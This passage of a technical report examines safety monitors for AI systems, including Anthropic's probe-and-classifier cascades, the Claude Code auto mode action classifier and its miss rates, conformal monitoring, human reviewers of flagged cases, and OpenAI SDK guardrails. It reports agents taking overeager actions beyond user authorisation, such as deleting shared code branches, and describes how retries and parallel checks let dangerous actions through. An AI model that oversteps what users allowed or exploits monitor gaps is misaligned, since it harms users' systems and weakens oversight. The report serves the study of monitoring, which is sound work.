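To reduce the cost, they built a cascade, in which a cheap check runs on everything and a more accurate one runs only on what the cheap check flags. If the cheap check costs *c*₁, the accurate check costs *c*₂, and a share *e* of the traffic goes on to the accurate check, the average cost is

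*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the more accurate second one, and about 10% of traffic went to the second, so the average compute was 0.43 *c*₂. A flag from the first classifier only sends a request to the second, so the designers could set the first one's threshold low without refusing many harmless requests.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Newer models and more efficient software had already cut the accurate classifier's compute by a factor of about three, and the cascade accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

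The lighter classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation because it ran on everything. The researchers therefore replaced it with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of internal signals that the guarded model has already produced. In the paper's example, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

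The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word doesn't trigger a flag. The 2025 output classifier was trained to predict the final label even during a harmless opening. The probe's training instead gives very little weight to passages the probe scores as harmless, so it can rate an opening as harmless and still flag what comes later.

Combining the probe, which depends on the model's own signals, with a separate classifier stopped more harmful answers than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores on the testers' requests also agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange, and when it escalates one, the verdict depends on a weighted average of both scores (55% probe, 45% classifier).

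| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Share of real traffic refused | Serious failures per million test requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% as much computing as the model it guards, down from 23.7%.

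Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%. Their table lists 0.073% for the previous generation, a reduction of about a third. This is a closer comparison than the one they make with the 0.38% from 2025, which would be a sevenfold reduction. The 2025 figure came from different classifiers guarding a different model, and it counted conversations instead of single requests. The final system refused slightly more than the cascade it replaced.

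The evidence on failures is even weaker. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 requests to the final system. At the previous generation's failure rate, that many requests would produce an average of 3.7 serious failures, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

### A cascade that checks actions

In Anthropic's Claude Code, a Claude model works as an agent, editing files and running commands on a user's computer. It normally asks the user to approve its actions. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier approves or rejects actions instead of the user. The classifier is an inline monitor of the model's actions, not its inputs.

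According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and edits inside the project folder go ahead without a check, because reads change nothing and users can undo the edits. A classifier checks all other actions, including system commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

Anthropic's classifier checks an agent's proposed actions in up to two stages. In the first, a model quickly answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it would block the action, the same model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. This second check takes less computation than a fresh one because the system has already processed nearly all the text. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive excuse can't influence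 the decision.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, among 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, among 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete copies of the code on a shared server.

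The slower step can only release actions that the filter would have blocked, so it reduces false alarms but can't reduce misses and will usually add some. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, it releases 810 and leaves 40 blocked. Out of 100 overeager ones, it releases about 10.

Whether the slower step is worth using depends on how common dangerous actions are. If they made up one action in 1,000, the slower step would let through about one more dangerous action in every 10,000 actions and spare the user about 810 needless blocks. It would be worth using if a dangerous action did less harm than roughly 800 needless blocks. Deleting a customer database would probably do more harm than that, though deleting a draft may do less.

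The sample of 52 actions is too small to measure this trade-off precisely. A miss rate of 17% means nine missed actions, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, so it is presumably an average of repeated runs. The much larger sample of artificial data leaks shows a similar threefold rise in misses, but a program generated those leaks, and many were deliberately disguised.

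The 52 cases also leave out any dangerous action that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it. A larger sample is hard to get because each case requires the agent to attempt something dangerous in real work and someone to record it.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history. A useful test therefore needs many cases where the user's permission is unclear. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) designed the first independent evaluation of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, around such cases.

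Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the miss rate on artificial attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7% after these changes. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Under its rules, the classifier must never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so it no longer has to judge consent for them.

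Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, partly because in a company study it had blocked more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

### Warnings, refusals and second attempts

Auto mode has two responses that let the agent keep working. In one, a separate monitor scans web pages, files and command output for planted instructions before they reach the agent. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to distrust the content and keep to the user's request. This is a continue policy with an inline input monitor, since the agent still reads the content. It is less risky than it would be alone because the action classifier still checks what the agent does next.

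It's hard to tell how much the warning helps. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, no planted instruction succeeded against its latest models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded against models running without these safeguards, so there were almost no successful attacks for the warning to prevent.

The other response applies to the agent's actions. When the classifier refuses an action, the system tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer way without trying to get around the refusal. The session continues, so a false alarm usually leads to one extra attempt. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks a person. If nobody is available, as in an automated job, it ends the process.

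With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a long session with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. If a single false alarm ended the session, more than half of such sessions would fail. With the fast filter alone, the same session would have 17 false alarms on average, close to the limit of 20, so the system would often call a person unnecessarily.

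Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get through, so the miss rate for single actions probably understates the risk from an agent that keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three would pass 43% of the time. The real figure is probably between 17% and 43%, because the classifier is likely to judge similar actions alike.

### Stopping an answer at a chosen false alarm rate

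Anthropic measured auto mode's false alarm rate after building the system. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests CRC Monitor on language models. With this monitor, the designer chooses the false alarm rate first, then calculates the threshold from it using a statistical method called conformal risk control (CRC).

A separate model, the verifier, reads the answer as it is generated and gives each step *t* a safety score *s*ₜ. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where *s*ₜ falls below a threshold λ, and the system can then stop generating the answer.

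Since a single low score is enough, false alarms add up over a long answer. A monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step would stop 18% of safe answers with 20 steps. Schirmer and colleagues therefore count whole answers. They take *n* answers that they know to be safe, try a threshold, and count the number *k* that it would have stopped at any step. Then they choose the highest threshold for which

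(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the chosen false alarm rate. With 99 safe answers and a limit of 5%, the threshold may stop at most four of them. The added 1 allows for the next answer, which the designer hasn't seen. With fewer than 19 safe answers, no threshold can meet a 5% limit, because even *k* = 0 gives a result above 0.05.

The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of test answers, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold with too many false alarms. The researchers also tried a stricter version that makes this unlikely, but it caught fewer bad answers. Both versions, like Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, require future cases to come from the same source as the test cases.

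In one set of experiments, the monitor had to stop wrong solutions to mathematics problems. In another, it had to stop harmful text. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* gives these results for a false alarm rate of 20%:

| Task | Bad answers caught | Average point at which the alarm came |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | about 80% | 35% of the way through |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 75% | 40% of the way through |
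| Harmful single answers | about 99.5% | 14% of the way through |
| Harmful conversations | 32% | 26% of the way through |

A more complex monitor, e-valuator, uses the whole history of scores. On mathematics, it caught about as many wrong solutions but raised its alarms later. It caught 54% of harmful conversations, but on average needed 55% of the conversation to do so.

Schirmer and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two rows largely to the verifier. For single answers, they used one trained on the same kind of data to detect harm token by token, while for conversations they used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. In their view, a monitor can only be as good as the scores it receives. Even with good scores, if the service shows text as it is generated, a user has read about a seventh of a typical harmful answer before the alarm.

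The same false alarm rate can also affect models very differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems. In 1,000 problems, the monitor would stop 180 of its correct solutions and 75 wrong ones, so about seven in ten alarms would be false. Mistral-7B solved 26%, so the monitor would stop 52 correct solutions and 592 wrong ones, and about one alarm in 12 would be false.

Running a verifier beside the model costs money, so the researchers also tried a free score, the probability that Mistral-7B gave to its own least likely token in each step. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, this score caught around half of the wrong solutions, while the verifier caught more than 90%. Anthropic's probe also reuses the guarded model's own computation, but it nearly matched a separate classifier, probably because Anthropic trained it to recognise harm, while a token's probability measures only how expected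 that token was.

A false alarm rate of 20% would be far too high for most services, and results at that rate may not hold at lower rates. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites an earlier test on four sets of agent tasks, which found that a monitor can rank good and bad cases well but still fail to give useful early alerts at a low false alarm rate.

### Measurements of delay and accuracy

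Tests from 2026 show that a check can take a few hundredths of a second or most of a task's total running time. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a small classifier that runs on the user's device and takes 22 milliseconds on average. The classifier wrongly flagged one of 238 harmless requests and missed six of 369 harmful ones. The developers reported these figures themselves, and one false alarm in 238 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%.

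*An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) reports that its chain of checks for roadside computers finishes within 118 milliseconds in 95% of cases. The chain's classifier had a false alarm rate of 2.7% and a miss rate of 2.0%. The large language models in the study, which ran in a data centre, took about four seconds by the same measure. The chain would add only about 3% to the wait for one of these models.

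Results vary much more for agents that control robots. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared several monitors on the same harmless tasks. The tasks took about 20 times as long with the slowest monitor as with no monitor, but only 0.91 times as long when Llama Guard checked the agent's plans. Llama Guard probably reduced the time by ending some tasks early, since it flagged 18.39% of the harmless tasks.

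The same classifier raised false alarms on only 2.68% of harmless tasks when it ran at the perception stage, before the agent made a plan. The agent then completed 59.2% of the harmless tasks, compared with 61.87% without a monitor. Another monitor, EMBGuard, flagged 26.76% of harmless tasks at the planning stage, and the agent completed only 45.15%. Also giving EMBGuard the robot's camera image reduced its false alarms to 18.12% but made harmful instructions harder to detect.

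In these tests, needless blocking was the main reason guarded agents completed fewer harmless tasks. False alarms are a security problem too, because anyone who can deliberately cause them can deny service to legitimate users.

Artificial Analysis compared classifiers from several companies on 7,232 requests. It worked with the chip maker NVIDIA, which produced several of the classifiers, but says it did the analysis independently. Some classifiers caught more harmful requests but also blocked more harmless ones, while others did less of both, so Artificial Analysis doesn't recommend one as the best.

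To measure delay, Artificial Analysis sent 450 of the requests to each classifier, one at a time, and ran nearly all the classifiers on its own powerful processors. This setup makes the classifiers easy to compare, but it leaves out the queues that form when thousands of people use a service at once. The test also covered only requests, not model outputs, and Artificial Analysis notes that the delay of an output check can be harder to hide.

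## Studies of people deciding about flagged cases

When Anthropic tested people who approve an AI agent's commands, fewer than one in seven stopped a clearly dangerous command. Real reviewers can therefore do far worse than those in the earlier comparison of responses, who were assumed to judge 80, 90 or 95% of flagged inputs correctly.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic published this experiment in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text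 had changed. Auto mode's classifier also judged the same commands.

Anthropic gives the totals and the number of commands on which the testers and the classifier disagreed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

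Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. People and the classifier thus tended to miss the same commands, much as a monitor and a model can share blind spots. A person reviewing the commands the classifier allowed would have added even less than the 13.6% suggests.

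Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. If testers who clicked faster got through more prompts before the dangerous one appeared, part of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

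There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers' own code was not at risk, and an engineer whose database is at risk may read more carefully. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic reports a false alarm rate of 0.4% on real actions for auto mode, which scored 89%, but gives no such rate for the testers.

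The biggest difference for the design of a safety monitor is that Claude Code asked for approval whether or not anything looked wrong, so a tester could answer 50 prompts without meeting a hazard. In a human-decided override, the person sees only what the monitor has flagged. About one flag in 12 was correct in the example with a million inputs, which gives a reviewer much more reason to look. The 13.6% result is therefore strong evidence against asking people to approve everything, but weaker evidence about people who review flags.

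### What users do with permission prompts

Anthropic's usage records fit the experiment, though some are weaker evidence than they seem. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which isn't necessarily careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless. If 99% are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they clearly read some requests. But people can reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

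By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Many users had therefore switched from a human-decided override to a continue policy, with no monitor to replace their own review.

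Anthropic also compared the harm done with and without auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

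This comparison doesn't establish that auto mode prevented harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in skill and in the work they do. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 12 of which involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag 190 manual sessions and 500 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm is equally common in both modes. The grader could also undercount harm in auto mode if it misses the same harmful actions as the auto mode classifier.

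Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment doesn't contradict this advice, because people may review a rare request more carefully than the fiftieth in a row.

### How often doctors override alerts

Hospitals have a much longer record of people responding to computer warnings. When a doctor enters a prescription, software compares it with the patient's record and may warn of an allergy, a high dose or a dangerous combination of drugs. The doctor can usually dismiss the warning. The doctor has the same task as a reviewer in a human-decided override and is interrupted only when the software finds something, although the software is checking a doctor's order rather than the input to a model.

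O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of alerts about drug combinations. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts on average, and the rate in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

Many overrides are correct. A patient may have taken the same two drugs together for years, or the doctor may already plan to check the patient's blood. To separate justified overrides from mistakes, researchers have pharmacists or doctors check a sample of overrides against patients' charts and clinical guidelines. In the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues cover, these reviewers judged anywhere from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides inappropriate.

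Much of this variation depends on the kind of alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, includes an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues that shows this clearly. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that were not justified.

| Alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged justified | All alerts overridden without justification |
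|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |
| Drug combination | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, but most of the allergy overrides were justified and most of the kidney overrides were not. The override rate alone would not have shown this difference. The type of alert doesn't reliably predict whether an override is justified either, since reviewers in an intensive care study judged 87.5% of kidney alert overrides justified.

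In that study, reviewers found 16.5 actual or potential cases of drug harm for every 100 inappropriate overrides by doctors, compared with 2.74 for every 100 appropriate ones. Part of the gap arises because an override is more likely to be judged inappropriate when the patient is at real risk. The gap still suggests that the reviewers' judgements reflect the danger to patients, which the doctors' own explanations may not. "Will monitor" is one of the most common reasons doctors give, but *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* notes that nothing confirms they were aware of the potential harm or had monitored the patient.

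The alerts can be useful even when doctors override most of them. *Making Healthcare Safer IV* found moderately strong evidence that prescribing software with such alerts reduces medication errors overall. If doctors heed one alert in five, and the ones they heed include warnings of serious hazards, the system can still prevent harm. However, doctors spend time on the other four and may stop reading the alerts.

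### Separating habit from judgement

In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one doctor said of the alerts that "you just click through them automatically", and another compared them to a game of whack-a-mole.

Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, tried to measure the habit of overriding alerts from computer logs. A hospital campus in Singapore had introduced an alert reminding doctors to consider removing urinary catheters, which can cause infections if left in for a long time. Over 20 months, 1,152 doctors received 66,049 of these alerts and dismissed 91.2% of them. They dismissed 72.5% of all the alerts in under three seconds, and 13% in under one second, which is hardly long enough to read the text. Doctors spent an average of 5.90 seconds on their first alert and 2.43 seconds on their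 sixtieth. Junior and senior doctors behaved alike.

The researchers gave each doctor a habit strength *H*, which starts at 0 and changes after each alert:

*H*ₜ₊₁ = *H*ₜ + α(*a*ₜ − *H*ₜ).

Here *a*ₜ is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast the habit forms. With α at 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise *H* from 0 to 0.65. A doctor whose *H* was one standard deviation higher had 64 to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert, depending on the value of α. The calculation adjusted for lasting differences between doctors and for details such as the patient's age and length of stay.

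This is good evidence that past dismissals predict future ones, but habit may not be the only reason. The alert reappeared each time a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason to keep it. A doctor received about eight alerts per patient on average. A doctor who read the first alert and decided the patient needed the catheter could sensibly dismiss the next seven in a second each, and *H* would rise just as it would for a doctor who never read any. The hospital could have reduced both kinds of dismissal by repeating the alert less often.

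In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that researchers rarely draw this distinction. Of 22 systematic reviews, only one defined how to measure alert fatigue, and only three reported inappropriate overrides. Ray and colleagues recommend recording how often staff respond appropriately when a system is new, then looking for a significant and lasting fall from that level. An operator of a safety monitor could do the same by having experts recheck a sample of reviewers' decisions. A high override rate from the first day suggests that the alerts are poor, whereas a falling rate of correct responses suggests a problem with the reviewers or their workload.

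### What to show a reviewer

What a reviewer sees on screen can also change the decision. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied this with photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Wind and heat often trigger the cameras, so most pictures show no animal. An AI system sorts the pictures and defers to a person on the 1% where people are likely to do better. The researchers estimated that this would cut human work from about 300 hours a month to three.

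In one study, 198 people recruited online each judged 80 pictures that an AI had deferred to humans. For a quarter of the pictures, participants saw no message about the AI. For the rest, they saw that it had deferred, what it had predicted, or both. They were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when they saw only that the AI had deferred. Across all the pictures, showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

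Showing the AI's predictions lowered people's accuracy because people followed the AI most when it was wrong. Compared with no message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, while a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. The researchers had chosen the pictures so that the AI was right on exactly half. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing the prediction would help once the AI was right on more than about 63% of the pictures. The AI was right on 57.7% of all the pictures it deferred, so hiding the prediction would still have been better, though by less than in the experiment.

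The deferral rule described earlier depends on the reviewer's accuracy on the deferred cases, which a general accuracy figure can badly overstate. Individual volunteers who had labelled the wider collection were right about 96% of the time, but the participants in this experiment, who were different people and had an unusually hard selection, did far worse. They also tended to fail on the same pictures as the AI. When they saw no prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the pictures it had classified correctly and on 50.5% of the others, which is no better than guessing.

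Bondi and colleagues suspect that the deferral message made people concentrate, but they didn't record how long anyone looked at a picture. They don't expect the same pattern with other data or more expert reviewers. Two specialists who took the test also did better when they saw that the AI had deferred, but the messages affected them in slightly different ways.

Another difference from a real review queue is that participants saw the deferral message on half of their pictures, so it marked the ones that needed care. In a queue that contains only deferred cases, every picture would carry the message, and it might lose its effect, as repeated alerts seem to do in hospitals.

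### Sending some scans to clinicians

In a larger study, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) examined how much a hospital could gain by choosing well between AI and clinicians. They present CoDoC, a system that uses only the confidence score of an existing diagnostic AI to decide whether to accept its answer or defer to clinicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023.

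CoDoC learns from past cases in which the score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis are all known. For each score, it estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right about patients with and without the disease, and it defers to the clinicians at the scores where they did better. Only 243 of the 12,169 past breast scans used for this step showed cancer, so the estimates at any single score would be erratic, and CoDoC smooths them across neighbouring scores.

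The main test used breast scans from 25,856 women in England, where two readers examine each scan and a third may settle disagreements. Biopsies over the next 39 months showed who had cancer.

| Method | Cancers found | False alarms among women without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 6.1% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 3.9% |
| CoDoC, deferring to the same readers | 68.3% | 3.1% |

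CoDoC found as many cancers as the readers and cut their work by 66%. The paper also reports 25% fewer false alarms, though the rounded figures in its table imply a drop of about 20%. For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false alarms with three of five commercial AI systems. With the other two, no rule based on the confidence score could have helped much, because the score didn't indicate well enough where the clinicians did better than the AI.

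Dvijotham and colleagues combined the AI's answers with decisions that readers had made years earlier during ordinary screening, so no clinician reviewed deferred scans for the test. Google DeepMind (2023) calls the setting "hypothetical". In real use, readers would know that the AI had deferred, and most of the easy scans would have been removed from the ones they see. In the Serengeti experiment, whose paper Dvijotham also co-wrote, knowing that the AI had deferred improved people's accuracy, but the same may not be true of radiologists.

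### Learning the threshold from reviewers

A system can also use reviewers' decisions to adjust the monitor's threshold.

Designers often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, point out that on a standard benchmark such thresholds let through 60 to 96% of the unfamiliar images. They call this the false positive rate, which this report calls the miss rate. Their method instead caps the miss rate, for example at 5%, and reduces the experts' work as far as that limit allows.

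At first, an expert reviews every input. The system calculates what share of the inputs labeled unfamiliar each possible threshold would have missed, then adds a safety margin that shrinks as labels accumulate. Once this total falls below 5% for some threshold, the system starts accepting inputs without review. It keeps moving towards the threshold that accepts the most inputs within the limit. In tests where conditions did not change, the method missed at most 5% of unfamiliar inputs.

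The system also has to learn about the hazards it accepts, so it sends the expert a random sample of accepted inputs, one in five in the experiments. This permanently adds to the expert's workload. At the retinal clinic's low threshold, the expert would review the 235 flagged scans in every 1,000 and another 153 of the accepted ones.

The initial period can require far more review. On artificial data, the system needed an average of 1,770 inputs before it could accept any without review when 20% were unfamiliar, and 14,167 when 2.5% were. In both cases, that is about 354 unfamiliar inputs. If the same number were needed where only 0.1% of inputs are hazardous, as in the earlier example, experts would first have to review about 354,000 inputs, which would take 11,800 hours at two minutes each. The method is therefore practical where hazards are fairly common, or where people already review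 everything and want to review less.

Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, use the same feedback to improve the score as well as the threshold. In some tests, this improved the share of familiar images that the system accepted by more than 40% compared with adjusting the threshold alone, while misses stayed below 5%. But the improved score was specialised to the kinds of unfamiliar image already used in the test. When the researchers switched to a harder kind, misses temporarily rose above the limit, and at first they rose further than with threshold adjustment alone.

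Yamada and colleagues assume that the experts' labels are correct, but acknowledge that this won't hold everywhere. The effect of errors depends on which hazards the reviewers overlook. If they overlook hazards at random, the estimated miss rate stays about right and the system learns more slowly. But if they overlook the most familiar-looking hazards, which the monitor also misses, those hazards are left out of the calculation, so the system underestimates its miss rate and accepts more than it should. Anthropic's testers and the Serengeti participants both made this second kind of error.

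Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILD*, limit physician review to at most 5% of the images. The reviewed images are chosen from those with scores near the border between familiar and unfamiliar, on the side where the monitor would probably accept them. The system stores these images and adjusts the scores of later ones that resemble them, without retraining.

Across four sets of medical images, this lowered the average miss rate from 72.63% to 60.26%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. Most of the improvement came from two of the sets. On tissue samples from bowel cancer, misses fell from 51% to 22%, but on breast tissue only from 78% to 77%. In the one set where the researchers varied the amount of review, reviewing more than 5% of images added little. Reviewing the same number of images at random lowered the average miss rate to 62.52%, so the method's choice of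 images accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the improvement.

Even after review, the monitor missed three in five unfamiliar images, so a fixed review budget doesn't guarantee safety. No physicians took part. The test used the images' known labels in place of physicians' answers, so the simulated reviewers never made a mistake.

### How long drivers need to take back control

Researchers have measured, mostly in simulators, how quickly drivers respond when an automated car signals them to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 such studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels about 80 metres. Averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, and more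 slowly when they were holding a device or looking at something else.

Many experiments give drivers only a few seconds to take control before a collision, so some of the short takeover times result from the deadline. Eriksson and Stanton removed the time pressure in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), and their 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. A system that allows only the average time would leave the slower drivers without enough.

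Drivers who take over from an automated driving system may not be in full control at first, even with both hands on the wheel. Gold and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers given the shorter warning decided faster but generally made worse decisions. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to become stable after they took over.

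A monitor that detects a problem one second before a crash can't use the driver as its fallback. Even if a person has the final say, the car needs its own fallback, which is to brake or keep itself safe until the driver is ready.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The oversight measures must suit the risk and the setting. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, but for some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must confirm a match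 before anyone acts on it. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these rules from August 2, 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in regulated products such as many medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, so the timetable may have changed.

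## How language-model services place their monitors and treat flagged requests

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, normally runs an agent and a safety check on a user's request at the same time. If the check flags the request, the SDK raises an error and the user gets no final answer. By then, the model may already have used tokens or run tools, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*. The developer can instead switch on a blocking mode, in which the agent starts only after the request passes the check.

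Blocking mode is an inline monitor. The default parallel mode resembles a parallel check with held output, but it holds only the final answer, not the agent's actions. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking mode when starting the agent would be too expensive or risky, and parallel mode when speed matters more than avoiding some wasted work.

In a chain of agents, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the last, so agents in the middle get neither. To check actions, OpenAI tells developers to attach a check to the tool itself. This check runs every time an agent calls the tool, and it can either skip the call and send the agent a message or end the run. But tool checks don't cover the SDK's built-in tools for controlling a computer, running system commands and editing files. These tools can probably do more damage than most custom ones, so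 developers who use them need another safeguard.

### How the SDK got a blocking mode

In March 2025, input checks could only run in parallel with the agent. In *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*, a user called rach (2025) proposed making the agent wait for the checks to finish. Rach's example was an agent with file-system access and a check meant to prevent deletions. If both start together, the agent may delete a file before the check finishes.

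One of the project's maintainers closed the proposal three days later. The maintainer wrote that the behaviour was intended and documented, and that a developer who wanted to wait could run the check separately first with a few lines of code. When Rach asked for the reason, the maintainer said it was latency. Most requests pass the check, and by the time they do, the agent has already made progress.

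Another user, adeelmc, reported a worse problem in a later version in *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*. OpenAI's own traces showed the agent calling tools after the check had flagged the input and raised its error. This may have happened because an error in one of several tasks running at once doesn't necessarily cancel the others. A known drawback of parallel checks is that the agent can act before the verdict, but acting after it is a fault, because the system already had the information it needed to stop.

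In late 2025, version 0.6.0 added the setting that makes the agent wait for input checks to finish before it starts. This deals with both complaints, because the agent can't run tools while it waits. OpenAI kept parallel mode as the default, so developers who don't know about the setting get the faster but riskier option.

### Parallel checks and streamed answers

NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* uses "parallel" in a different sense. Several checks run at the same time as each other, but all finish before the request reaches the main model. The example combines a check for harmful content with one that keeps a customer service bot on topic, so a user who asks for a joke about quantum gravity gets a fixed apology. This is still an inline monitor and can still block requests, but running the checks together cuts the delay to roughly that of the slowest one.

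NVIDIA recommends running checks in parallel when they spend most of their time waiting for other services, but not when they compete for one processor. It also advises against running them in parallel when one check rewrites the input, for example to remove a name, because another check may read the text either before or after the change.

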